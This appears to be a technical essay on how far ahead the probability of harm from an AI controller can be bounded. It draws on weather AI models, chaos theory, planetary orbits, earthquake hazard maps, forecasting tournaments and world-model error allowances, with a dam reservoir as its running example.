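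Another of their experiments suggests that AI models learn a smoother version of the atmosphere. They trained a network to run the weather backwards, and it stayed skilful for 6.5 days into the past. Running the physical equations backwards fails almost immediately, because friction normally erases small differences but in reverse makes them grow explosively.

Selz and Craig also blame the training data, but for a different reason. Records of past weather contain errors about a thousand times larger than the ones in their test, so a model cannot learn from them how tiny errors affect a forecast. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same defect in networks trained on a simulated atmosphere, which has no measurement errors. This supports their own explanation that the training data are too coarse, since coarse data would cause the defect even if they were free of error.

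Vonich and Hakim suggest that the missing growth may not be a defect. If GraphCast can follow the real atmosphere for a month without it, perhaps small motions disturb large weather systems less than theory predicts. Selz and Craig trust the physics-based models more. Their case seems stronger for now, because GraphCast's month-long forecasts relied on knowledge of the later weather and partly on cancelling the model's own errors. Its grid was also too coarse to represent the small motions.

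### Accurate forecasts with the wrong uncertainty

A harm bound depends on how large a forecast's error could be on a bad day, which average accuracy does not measure. Suppose the errors in the reservoir's inflow forecasts follow a bell curve. The controller keeps the calculated risk of overtopping at the town's limit of 2.7 in a million per day by leaving enough room in the lake for an error of 4.55 standard deviations.

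Suppose the forecasts are as accurate as before, but the model's standard deviation is 20% too small. The spare room then covers only 3.64 true standard deviations, and the daily risk is about 1.4 in 10,000. Over ten years, the risk of overtopping is about 39% instead of 1%. Ranges that should contain the true inflow 90% of the time would contain it 81% of the time, so a routine check would make the problem look much milder.

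AI ensembles can also have too much spread. *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026) found that ECMWF's physics-based ensemble had too little spread in its wind forecasts, while the AI ensemble had far too much at short lead times. Too much spread is safer than too little because it usually makes a harm bound looser than necessary.

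The missing butterfly effect has not visibly harmed everyday forecasts. Selz and Craig explain that the errors in today's starting states are so large that the growth of tiny ones hardly matters. The defect would matter if someone used such a model to estimate how far ahead a guarantee could reach with much better sensors. An estimate based on Pangu-Weather would keep rising as the sensors improved, long after one based on ICON had levelled off.

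### Record-breaking weather

The storms most likely to overtop a dam may be worse than any in the records an AI model was trained on. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) warn in their review, *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, that AI models can do worse than physics-based ones on unprecedented extremes.

Many models forecast extremes poorly, partly because of how they are trained. Suppose a storm will hit either the valley above the dam or the next valley, with equal probability. A model trained to minimise its average squared error will forecast moderate rain in both valleys and a flood in neither. Ensemble models avoid this by producing some forecasts with the storm in one valley and some with it in the other.

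Ensembles can still forecast extremes badly, because their training data can be wrong about extremes too. Beucler and colleagues compared forecasts of 2023's Typhoon Saola from Pangu-Weather and GenCast, an AI ensemble model. Both gave broadly realistic tracks for the first few days but forecast the storm's strength poorly, as expected given the biased cyclone intensities in their training data. A small additional model recovered much of the missing skill by estimating the storm's strength from the forecast conditions around it. ECMWF likewise finds that AIFS forecasts cyclone tracks well but tends to make the storms too weak.

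Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that AI weather models can learn from similar events in other regions, so a model might predict a storm unlike any a town has had before. It has less relevant data to learn from if nothing comparable has happened anywhere.

Failing to predict rare extremes barely lowers a model's average skill score. A once-in-a-century flood occurs on about one day in 36,500, so a model could miss every such flood and still score extremely well. But those rare days account for almost all of the risk that a dam overtops within ten years.

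## Can the probability of harm be known when the course of events cannot?

The town may be able to learn how likely a flood is within ten years without knowing when it will come. Lorenz's three equations for a heated fluid show how this is possible. *Weather, Climate and the Nature of Predictability* illustrates a long run of the equations, which traces a shape with two lobes. The state circles in one lobe for a while, then crosses to the other. A tiny error in the starting state soon makes it impossible to predict which lobe the state will be in at a given moment. But the lobes are mirror images, so in the long run the state spends half its time in each. The right forecast for a distant moment is therefore a 50% chance of each lobe, whatever the starting state.

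Chaos prevents long-range forecasts of a system's state at each moment, but the probabilities of different outcomes can still be predictable. Bounding the probability of harm requires only those probabilities. Palmer and Hagedorn (2006), in *Predictability of Weather and Climate*, recommend thinking of all weather and climate prediction in terms of probabilities. Past the predictability horizon, the forecast reverts to the base rate, which is still much more informative than knowing nothing. Someone who knew nothing about a river couldn't say whether its ten-year flood risk was 1% or 50%.

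### Two kinds of predictability

Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, distinguished two kinds of climate prediction. The first concerns the order of events, for example whether next winter will be colder than normal. The second concerns how the climate's statistics would change if an outside influence changed. His example was a doubling of the carbon dioxide in the air. Such a prediction would describe the new climate but not when particular events would occur in it.

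Predictions of the first kind depend on present conditions, while predictions of the second kind depend on outside influences on the system. For the reservoir, a forecast of Thursday's inflow is of the first kind, and an estimate of how much more often the lake would overtop if the operators kept it a metre higher is of the second. A bound on the probability of harm over ten years is mostly of the second kind, because today's weather affects only the first couple of weeks of that period.

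Some present conditions matter for longer. Lorenz pointed to sea surface temperature, which changes slowly and shifts the range of likely weather while it lasts. Similarly, deep mountain snow in March raises the chance of a flood in May, although nobody can forecast the storm that would cause it. Lorenz's extreme case was the ice sheets, which change so slowly that a forecaster who says the next ice age will not begin within a century will almost certainly be right.

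Lorenz noticed that if the next decade is predictable because the ocean is in an unusual state, that decade is a poor sample of the long run. Modellers who want long-run statistics therefore have to run their simulations well past the range of first-kind predictability, and longer still for systems that vary more slowly.

### How much a forecast adds to the base rate

Climate researchers, including DelSole and Tippett in 2007, have measured predictability as the information that a forecast adds to the base rate. *Quantifying the Predictability of ENSO Complexity* (2022) uses this measure, called relative entropy, to study El Niño. If p is the forecast probability of each outcome and q is its base rate, then

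information added = Σ p log₂(p/q),

where the sum runs over all the outcomes and the result is in bits. Suppose that the river runs dangerously high on 10% of days in the wet season.

| Lead time | Forecast chance of a high river | Information added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 80% | 1.97 bits |
| 5 days | 30% | 0.22 bits |
| 10 days | 12% | 0.003 bits |
| 30 days | 10% | 0 |

The measure is zero only when the forecast and the base rate are identical, so it defines the predictability horizon exactly. It is also above zero when a forecast only narrows the range of outcomes. For example, a confident forecast of average rain adds information because it implies that a flood is less likely than usual.

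The average over many forecasts is called mutual information, and *Stochastic thermodynamics and predictability of Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes* (2026) lists it among the tools for assessing the limits of forecast skill. If anomalies follow a bell curve, a forecast with an anomaly correlation of r adds −½ log₂(1 − r²) bits on average. That is 1.2 bits at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.32 bits at 0.6, ECMWF's threshold for a useful forecast.

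A forecast can be far from the base rate because it is wrong, so this distance measures skill only if the forecast probabilities are right. *Long-Range Climate Forecasts Using Data Clustering and Information Theory* (Giannakis, 2011) describes a companion measure for model error, the information that an imperfect model lacks compared with the true one. If a model gives a 2% chance of a high river when the true chance is the same as the base rate, 10%, its forecast differs from the base rate by 0.07 bits, all of which is error.

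### Mercury's next five billion years

The planets provide an example of a long-range probability. Their motion is chaotic, but errors grow slowly. *Is the Solar System stable?* (Laskar, 2012) reports that an error of 15 metres in Earth's position grows to about 150 metres after 10 million years and to 150 million kilometres, Earth's distance from the Sun, after 100 million years. Astronomers can therefore calculate precise orbits for a few tens of millions of years. Beyond 100 million years, any single calculation shows only one of many possible futures.

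In August 2008, Laskar and his colleague Gastineau began running 2,501 simulations of the solar system. Each covered 5 billion years, roughly the time until the Sun becomes a red giant. The starting states differed very slightly and all fitted the observations, so Laskar treats the results as equally likely futures. In about 1% of them, Mercury's orbit became dangerously stretched, often so much that the planet could hit Venus or the Sun. In one of these cases, Mars's orbit then stretched as well, and even Earth and Venus could collide.

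Even thousands of simulations leave a wide margin of error in the estimated probability of a rare event. *Long-term dynamics of the solar system inner planets* (2021) reports 16 collisions in the 2,501 runs, or 0.64%, with a 98% confidence interval from 0.36% to 1.13%, a roughly threefold range.

Abbot, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Simple physics and integrators accurately reproduce Mercury instability statistics*, pooled 9,601 simulations from four sets. The sets used different time steps and approximations of general relativity, and only some included the Moon or Pluto, but their results agreed within sampling error. A fifth set gave a higher risk for part of the period, probably because its time step was too long.

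The pooled risk of an unstable orbit is about 0.1% by 3 billion years and 1% by 5 billion. Extending the trend backwards gives about 0.01% for the next billion years. Spreading the 1% evenly over the 5 billion years would give 0.2% for that first billion, nearly twenty times as much. Dividing the probability for a long period evenly is therefore not a reliable way to find the risk for a shorter one.

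These probabilities also depend on which physics the model includes. General relativity makes Mercury's stretched orbit turn slightly faster, which keeps it further out of step with Jupiter's. When Laskar ran 1,000 simulations of a simplified model without relativity, Mercury's orbit became extremely stretched in more than half of them, though he had expected this version to be more stable.

All of these simulations left out other stars. Kaib and Raymond (2025), in *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future*, added stars that pass near the Sun and found that this raises the odds of Mercury becoming unstable by about 50 to 80%. In this case, leaving out a cause distorted the estimate more than chaos did. They put the chance that Earth will collide with another planet or leave the solar system at about 0.2%. Passing stars are the most likely cause of instability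 for the next 4 to 4.5 billion years, because a close pass is equally likely at any time, whereas instabilities from within the solar system usually take billions of years to develop.

### A flood once in 1,000 years

Suppose that a flood too large for any controller to handle comes once in 1,000 years on average, and that the risk is the same every year. If R is this average interval, or return period, the chance of at least one such flood within the safety horizon T is

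1 − e^(−T/R).

A flood with a 0.1% chance of occurring each year has a 1% chance of occurring within ten years and a 63% chance within 1,000 years, as does one with a daily risk of 2.7 in a million. The 1,000-year figure is below 100% because floods don't occur at regular intervals. There is a 37% chance that 1,000 years will pass without one and a 26% chance that they will bring two or more. After 999 years without a flood, the risk for the next ten years is still 1%.

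These floods alone account for almost all of the risk the town tolerates. Even a perfect controller would barely meet the limit, with almost no allowance left for a jammed gate or a mistake by the AI. The town can therefore work out, without forecasting any particular flood, that it would have to raise the dam, build a larger spillway or accept more risk.

### Earthquake hazard maps

The US Geological Survey (USGS) says in *Can you predict earthquakes?* that no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake. *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* (Stein, Geller and Liu, 2012) describes one attempt by the agency. Part of the San Andreas fault near Parkfield, California, had produced earthquakes of magnitude 6 about every 22 years, most recently in 1966. The USGS predicted with 95% confidence that the next would come before 1993. It came in 2004, with no detectable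 warning signs.

Seismologists can still estimate probabilities. To make a hazard map, they combine the probabilities of all the earthquakes that could shake a place. A common type of map shows the level of shaking that each place has a 10% chance of exceeding within 50 years. *Why do seismic hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict historical intensity observations?* (Salditch, Gallahue and colleagues, 2024) explains that these maps use the constant-risk formula above, so a 10% chance in 50 years means a return period of 475 years. Building codes rely on such maps because a building that will stand for decades has to withstand an earthquake at any time in that period.

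Critics doubt that the probabilities are right. According to Stein and colleagues, Japan's 2010 map gave parts of the Tohoku coast less than a 0.1% chance of strong shaking in 30 years, or less than once in 30,000 years on average. The magnitude 9 earthquake of March 2011 shook the coast within two years, and its tsunami poured over 10-metre sea walls. The mapmakers had expected nothing above magnitude 8 there because they assumed that separate segments of the offshore trench would not break together, but five segments did in 2011.

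Their assumption had seemed reasonable because, in data from 1980, magnitude 9 earthquakes occurred only where young ocean floor was sinking quickly, which was not the case off Tohoku. But such earthquakes happen less than once a decade worldwide, and reliable measurements began only around 1950. The pattern disappeared as more data came in. Stein and colleagues conclude that earthquake records are almost always too short and that mapmakers fill the gaps with their preconceptions. They want mapmakers to publish the uncertainties and test each map against simple alternatives, such as one with the same hazard everywhere.

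One surprise doesn't prove a probability wrong, however, because unlikely events sometimes happen. In *Insights into earthquake hazard map performance from shaking history simulations*, Vanneste, Stein and colleagues (2018) simulated 10,000 histories of shaking in imaginary regions where they knew the true risks. The hazard maps were right on average, but individual histories often differed from them. In a quiet region, shaking should exceed the map's 500-year level at 10% of places within 50 years, but the share in individual histories ranged from almost none to 90%. Fifty years of observations there could not reveal that a map understated the hazard by 93% or overstated it by more than 200%.

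Longer records at first seemed to show the opposite fault. Salditch and colleagues compared maps of California, Japan, Italy, Nepal and France with historical reports going back 162 to 2,200 years, and every map predicted more shaking than people had reported. Most of the discrepancy seems to come from the equations that convert instrument readings into the scales used for historical reports. Correcting these equations for California removed 40 to 70% of the discrepancy, and the researchers found no evidence of a systematic fault in the mapping method.

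Instrument readings avoid the conversion problem but cover a shorter period. *Testing three seismic hazard models for Italy via multi-site observations* used about fifty years of readings from 143 stations. All three models overpredicted the more frequent levels of shaking but were compatible with the readings for the rarer levels. This compatibility is weak support for the models, because so few stations recorded any rare shaking.

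The method of combining probabilities has done fairly well in these tests, but confirming the figures for one place could take centuries. Astronomers have an easier task because they know the laws of planetary motion well enough to simulate thousands of futures, whereas seismologists don't understand why some ruptures stop after a short distance and others spread.

### When the base rate can support a harm bound

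The base rate can support a harm bound only if the system's statistics are stable. Lorenz called a system transitive if it has only one set of long-run statistics, and intransitive if it has several and chance may decide which one lasts forever. An "almost intransitive" system, the troublesome case in between, behaves one way for a long time and then switches. Researchers had suggested that the climate does this when it moves in and out of ice ages.

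Suppose the river alternates between long dry and wet periods of equal length. Overwhelming floods come once in 500 years in the wet periods and never in the dry ones. The long-run rate is once in 1,000 years, so the average ten-year risk is 1%. But a town in the middle of a wet period faces a ten-year risk of 2%, so a bound of 1% would be false for it. The verifier must either know which period the river is in or use the higher figure.

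Outside forcing can also move the base rate. Beucler and colleagues note that a well-calibrated forecast should return to the climate's statistics once present conditions no longer improve it, and those statistics may shift as the world warms. Not every model returns to them. In one set of tests, models built for weather forecasting often did worse than the long-run average after about ten days. Human affairs may have no stable base rate.

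The second requirement is enough data on rare events. If the town has 100 years of records without an overwhelming flood, its engineers can be 95% confident only that such floods happen less often than about once in 33 years. That allows a ten-year risk of up to 26%, a bound too loose to be useful. To establish a bound of 1%, they have to extrapolate from smaller floods or simulate large ones, and the bound then depends on the extrapolation or simulation being right.

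Finally, either the AI must not change the statistics or the model must predict how it will change them. The reservoir's records come from a time when people operated the gates. They probably opened them when heavy rain was coming, so open gates and a rising lake often appear together in the data. A model that learned only from this pattern could predict that opening the gates makes the lake rise. The operator of the dam upstream might also release water more freely once the new controller proves good at leaving room for it.

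Climate modellers face the same difficulty. Beucler and colleagues point out that history contains only one run of the climate, in which greenhouse gases and other influences changed together. They argue that researchers must give an AI climate model these influences as separate inputs, so that they can vary one at a time, and must test the model in conditions outside its training data. In a recent comparison, several AI models reproduced the main features of the atmosphere since 1979, but their responses diverged when researchers raised the sea surface temperature uniformly in the simulations. A model that reproduces past statistics may therefore still fail to predict the effects of a new policy.

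### Valid bounds that no longer guide a choice

Even when all these conditions hold, a valid bound may not help anyone choose between two actions. Suppose the controller has to decide tonight whether to release some water, and the verifier calculates the probability that the lake will overtop on a particular day next April. Both options correctly get the same probability, because tonight's release will no longer affect the lake by then.

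The problem is more serious when an action has lasting effects that the model cannot resolve. For example, two maintenance plans for the gates might have true ten-year risks of 0.2% and 0.8%. Engineers can predict next year's wear quite well under each plan, but they know so little about later years that the verifier must assume the same worst case for both. If each plan gets a bound of 0.9%, both pass the town's 1% limit, and the bounds give the town no reason to prefer the plan with a quarter of the risk. If the worst case pushed both bounds to 3%, the town would have to reject both plans.

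Earthquake maps can fail in a similar way. *Comparing the Performance of Japan's Earthquake Hazard Maps* checked the national maps against 510 years of shaking. The real maps were worse at predicting what fraction of places would exceed the mapped level than maps with the same hazard everywhere or maps with the hazards shuffled at random. A uniform map can be accurate for the country as a whole but useless for deciding which towns should strengthen their buildings first. But the real maps came closer to the strongest shaking at each place, so they contained some information about where the danger was greater.

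Long-run probabilities are most useful for choices that stay in place for a long time. Stein and colleagues describe how a coastal town could choose the sea wall height that minimizes the sum of the building cost and the expected losses from tsunamis. This requires the probability of each size of tsunami but no dates. Similarly, the reservoir town can use the base rate of floods to decide how much room to leave in the lake throughout the wet season, but the controller needs an inflow forecast to decide whether to open the gates tonight.

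## How far ahead can human affairs be forecast?

Many of the harms that people fear from AI would result from the choices of users, companies and governments. Nobody has equations for a parliament or a stock market like those for air and water, so researchers ask people for probabilities and later compare the answers with what happened. They have many results for lead times of less than a year, far fewer for five years, and almost none beyond ten.

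### Expert political judgement

In the late twentieth century, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists for the probabilities of political and economic events one, three or five years ahead. He reported the results in his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields, and to beat base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and the economy. Accuracy fell with lead time, at a rate that depended on the region, the period and the topic. Some reviewers took the book as proof that experts know next to nothing about the future. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, reply that it did not show experts' forecasts to be as bad as random guesses. The book had no direct evidence about forecasts beyond five years.

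Later tournaments identified "superforecasters", people whose records are much better than average. Tetlock and colleagues estimated that selecting them improved accuracy by 25 to 40%, and that training forecasters improved it by 8 to 12%. Both estimates come from short-range questions.

### Forecasts over 25 years

Tetlock had also asked a few people to look further ahead. In 1988, 13 forecasters considered 21 possible nuclear powers, nearly all of them countries. For each one, they gave the probability that it would declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters did the same for a similar list and for 40 possible border changes, including secessions. By 2022, Tetlock and his co-authors could score all the answers.

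The main measure of accuracy was the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. The table compares the forecasters with two simple rules. One always predicts no change. The other always predicts the base rate, the share of the listed events that happened within the period, which nobody could have known in advance.

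| Questions and period | Specialists | Other forecasters | Base rate | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

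Over 25 years, the nuclear specialists' error was about half that of the base rate. On borders, specialists beat the base rate by only a little over a tenth and did no better than anyone else. Errors grew about 2.5 times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues suggest this may be because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, whereas nobody knows comparable principles for secession.

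Tetlock chose slow-moving questions for the study, where less than a quarter of the possible changes would happen in 25 years, because he wanted to see whether long-range skill existed at all. That made the task easier, but the forecasters spent only roughly a minute per country and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, which made it harder. As a result, 65% of all their forecasts were zero.

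The nuclear result also rests on only three countries. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. A 25-year forecast made in 1997 earned credit for Pakistan's test one year later, and no test came more than 18 years after a forecast. The specialists showed skill at judging what would happen at some point within 25 years, not at seeing 25 years ahead. Judging what will happen within a period is the relevant skill for a harm bound, which also covers a whole period.

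Underestimates are the dangerous errors when bounding the probability of harm. Border specialists gave the listed changes an average probability of about 6% over five years, and 10% of them happened. Forecasters also tended to raise their probabilities too little for longer periods. If the risk is constant, a 10% chance in five years becomes 41% in 25 years, but most people who started at 10% or more gave lower long-range figures than a constant risk would imply. They may have expected the risk to fall, though Tetlock and colleagues doubt that this would have been right for 1997 to 2022.

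Older predictions are hard to use as additional data. Open Philanthropy found that many historical long-range forecasts are too vague to score, and checking others would require data that may no longer be reliable or available.

### Forecasts of AI progress

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, on threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those outcomes with the forecasts.

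Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

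The forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Adjusting every forecast toward faster progress would therefore not have corrected both errors.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. The median did not beat the trend rule, and there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule. These rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or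 unlikely events that did not happen.

Short-range accuracy does not yet show whose long-range forecasts to trust, though the Forecasting Research Institute had hoped it would. The correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about the risks by 2100 were all close to zero. If one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 1% and another at 20%, their records so far give little reason to prefer either figure. More questions will resolve in 2030.

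### AI forecasters

AI systems have recently caught up with the best human forecasters on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, scores forecasts on data series such as share prices and on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models and searches for current information. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large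 as the observed one 41% of the time.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the comparison uses human scores from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that it has to extrapolate from the 2024 scores and that this becomes less reliable as time passes. It planned a new round of human forecasting for the autumn of 2026.

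The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem by giving people and AI systems the same questions at about the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. If an event happens, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probability to the professionals', so they score about −20 if they gave the event 41% and the professionals gave it 50%. The bots averaged −20 in the second quarter of 2025. They averaged −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

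These results provide little evidence about long lead times. The spring questions, which Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) analyses, opened between January and April and resolved by May. ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years ahead, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that those resolved by April 2026 were mostly the ones with the shortest lead times. Since its human forecasts date from mid-2024, ForecastBench cannot yet compare people and AI at lead times much beyond two years. Nobody knows whether AI forecasts lose accuracy faster or more slowly than human ones over five or ten years. Tests on past decades would not settle this, because the models were trained on text that describes what happened.

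Bounding harm also requires conditional forecasts, because a world model must predict what would happen if the AI took each possible action. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, and asks how well this success carries over to other types, including conditional questions such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Forecasts about actions the AI doesn't take can't be scored, because nobody can observe what would have followed.

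### Why social base rates are less reliable

When events are too far ahead to forecast, base rates can still bound the probability of harm. This works for floods if the records are long enough and the river's statistics stay stable, but base rates for social events are less reliable.

There are few comparable cases, and the rate depends on which ones count as comparable. Three of the 21 candidates on Tetlock's 1988 list declared themselves nuclear powers within 25 years, a rate of 14%. If the list had included all roughly 200 countries, the rate would have been 1.5%. No formula determines which countries belong on the list. Iceland clearly doesn't, but Sweden and Brazil are harder to judge.

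Some of the worst events have no cases at all. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Even if the risk had been constant, 81 years without such an attack would show with 95% confidence only that these attacks happen less than about once every 27 years on average, which allows a risk of up to 60% over the next 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues point out that history runs only once, so nobody can tell whether the yearly risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5% or a billion times smaller. At 5% a year, the chance of 25 years without a nuclear war would still have been 28%.

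Good scores can hide mistakes about rare events. In 1997, the nuclear specialists gave a nuclear attack within ten years an average probability of 5%, while the other forecasters gave it 13%. No attack came, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if one had come. Large samples help only with events that happen often. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The platforms' probabilities generally matched how often events occurred but were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas.

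Tetlock and colleagues expect accuracy to fall faster when base rates are volatile, for example during a sudden wave of border changes. They suggest that the best forecasters may be especially vulnerable, because they came closest to compounding a steady risk over time, which works well only while the risk stays steady.

Unlike the weather, people react to forecasts, and their reactions can change the probability of what was forecast. Suppose the reservoir town announces that its lake will probably run low in August. Farmers may fill their tanks in July and empty the lake sooner, or use less water and prevent the shortage. Similarly, a published warning that a country is close to building a nuclear bomb can lead to sanctions that stop it, or frighten a neighbour into starting its own programme.

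Finally, an AI system can change the behaviour that the base rate describes. For example, human drivers might become more aggressive around driverless cars. The AI forecasts from 2022 show how hard it is to allow for such changes. Even the experts gave, on average, only a 25% probability to the progress that followed within three years.

### Proving safety for everything people might do

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a way to avoid forecasting human behaviour. They doubt that anyone could build a model of it that is both accurate and understandable, and note that an accurate one would itself amount to a human-level AI. Their alternative is a nondeterministic world model, which lists possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier checks every one. The reservoir's world model treats the operator of the upstream dam this way.

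If B is the set of behaviours, the harm bound for a period T is

d = max P_b(harm within T), taken over every b in B.

P_b is the probability of harm if people behave in way b.

The proof still holds when people react to a forecast, or to the AI itself, as long as their reaction is in the set of behaviours the proof covers. For example, the operator may become careless because the new controller is so good. If the verifier has already checked careless behaviour, the bound still holds, and nobody has to estimate how likely carelessness is.

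But the bound can weaken quickly as the set B grows and the period T lengthens. Suppose the town's lake has room for another 10 million cubic metres and the controller can release at most 2 million a day. If the operator upstream may release up to r million a day, the lake can fill in 10/(r − 2) days, even without rain. For r up to 2, it never fills without rain. The table shows whether the operator's releases alone could overtop the dam, assuming the upper lake has enough water.

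| Most the operator may release per day | Within 3 days | Within 7 days | Within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million m³ | No | No | No |
| 3 million m³ | No | No | Yes |
| 4 million m³ | No | Yes | Yes |
| 7 million m³ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Wherever the answer is "yes", the bound is 1, however unlikely it is that a real operator would do such a thing.

Combining free choices with chance events can weaken the bound just as much. Suppose that on 1% of days a storm leaves the lake so full that a large release from upstream would overtop the dam. An operator who makes large releases on 1% of days, whatever the weather, would overtop the dam on one day in 10,000, or with a probability of about 0.3% in 30 days. But if the set allows a large release on any day, it also allows one on every stormy day, and the verifier has to assume that this happens. The risk is then 1% per day, 26% in 30 days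 and 97% in a year.

A modeller can tighten the bound by finding good reasons to shrink the set, and the best are physical limits. If the upper lake held only 8 million cubic metres and no water was flowing into it, every "yes" in the table would become "no". A contract that limits releases to 2 million cubic metres a day would have the same effect, but the guarantee would hold only while the operator kept to the contract. Leaving a behaviour out of the set amounts to forecasting that nobody will do it. Japan's earthquake mapmakers made a similar judgement when they ruled out anything above magnitude 8 off Tohoku.

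The method works worst when the AI acts mainly by influencing people. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, and point out that whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world. One of these is what the reader does with the advice. If we assume nothing about what readers will do, some of them could cause harm after almost any answer, so the bound on the probability of harm is 1 whether the chatbot is careful or reckless. A bound below 1 requires assumptions about how readers will respond, and the evidence for those assumptions must come from observing people.

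Longer periods also make it harder to justify a small set of possible behaviours. In a day, the operator upstream can do little except move the gates, but over ten years the owner might raise the dam, sell it to a company with other priorities, or stop maintaining it. A list of behaviours that is complete for the first day may therefore omit important ones later in the decade.

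## How fast does an imperfect world model loosen a harm bound?

Every world model contains mistakes. It may leave out something the operator upstream could do, or give a storm the wrong probability. A harm bound correctly proved from such a model can still be lower than the real risk, so it needs an allowance for the model's errors that grows with the safety horizon.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the simplest version in a footnote. Suppose that a policy provably stays safe for n steps in the world model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most e at each step. Then the policy stays safe for n steps in the real world with probability at least

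(1 − e)ⁿ.

The footnote has no derivation, but one is worth working through because it shows what "wrong" has to mean.

### Running the model alongside the world

The derivation uses a coupling, which runs two random processes side by side and makes them agree as often as possible. Here the processes are the real reservoir and the modelled one, which start at the same level and have the same controller. Suppose these are the probabilities for tomorrow's weather.

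| Tomorrow | Real probability | Model's probability | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 68% | 70% | 68% |
| Ordinary rain | 26% | 25% | 25% |
| Heavy storm | 6% | 5% | 5% |

The two columns share the smaller figure in each row, and these figures add up to 98%. We can therefore draw the weather for both processes so that it matches 98% of the time, while each process still follows the probabilities in its own column. The processes separate in the other 2% of cases, so e is 2%.

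If the two processes match tomorrow, they start the next day from the same state and match again with probability at least 1 − e. They therefore match for all n steps with probability at least (1 − e)ⁿ. Until they separate, the real lake behaves exactly as the modelled one does. If the modelled lake never overtops, the real one can overtop only if the two have separated, which has probability at most 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

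Most proofs leave some risk inside the model as well. If the modelled lake overtops with probability at most d₀, the real lake does so with probability at most

d₀ + 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

This allowance assumes that harm follows the first mismatch, though the real lake might be safe after it. Bian and Abate (2017) prove in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* that no smaller allowance works in general. In their example, harm is impossible from one state and has probability e at each step from another, so the probabilities of harm within n steps differ by exactly 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

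In a particular case, the allowance can be much larger than the real error. Bian and Abate also model the weather at a holiday resort and ask how likely two consecutive rainy days are within the next three. They simplify the model by sorting humidity into 1,000 bands. The simplified model gives 36.54%, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.3 percentage points. The exact answer is 36.58%, so the real error is about a seventh of the guaranteed limit.

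### What counts as an error

The error e is the largest gap between the real and modelled probabilities of any set of outcomes, called the total variation distance.

By this standard, a model that predicts a single exact value is almost always wrong. If it predicts a lake level of 40.00 metres and the real level is 40.01, e is 100% because the two values do not overlap. To avoid this, the model has to predict a spread of levels, or the modeller has to group similar levels together.

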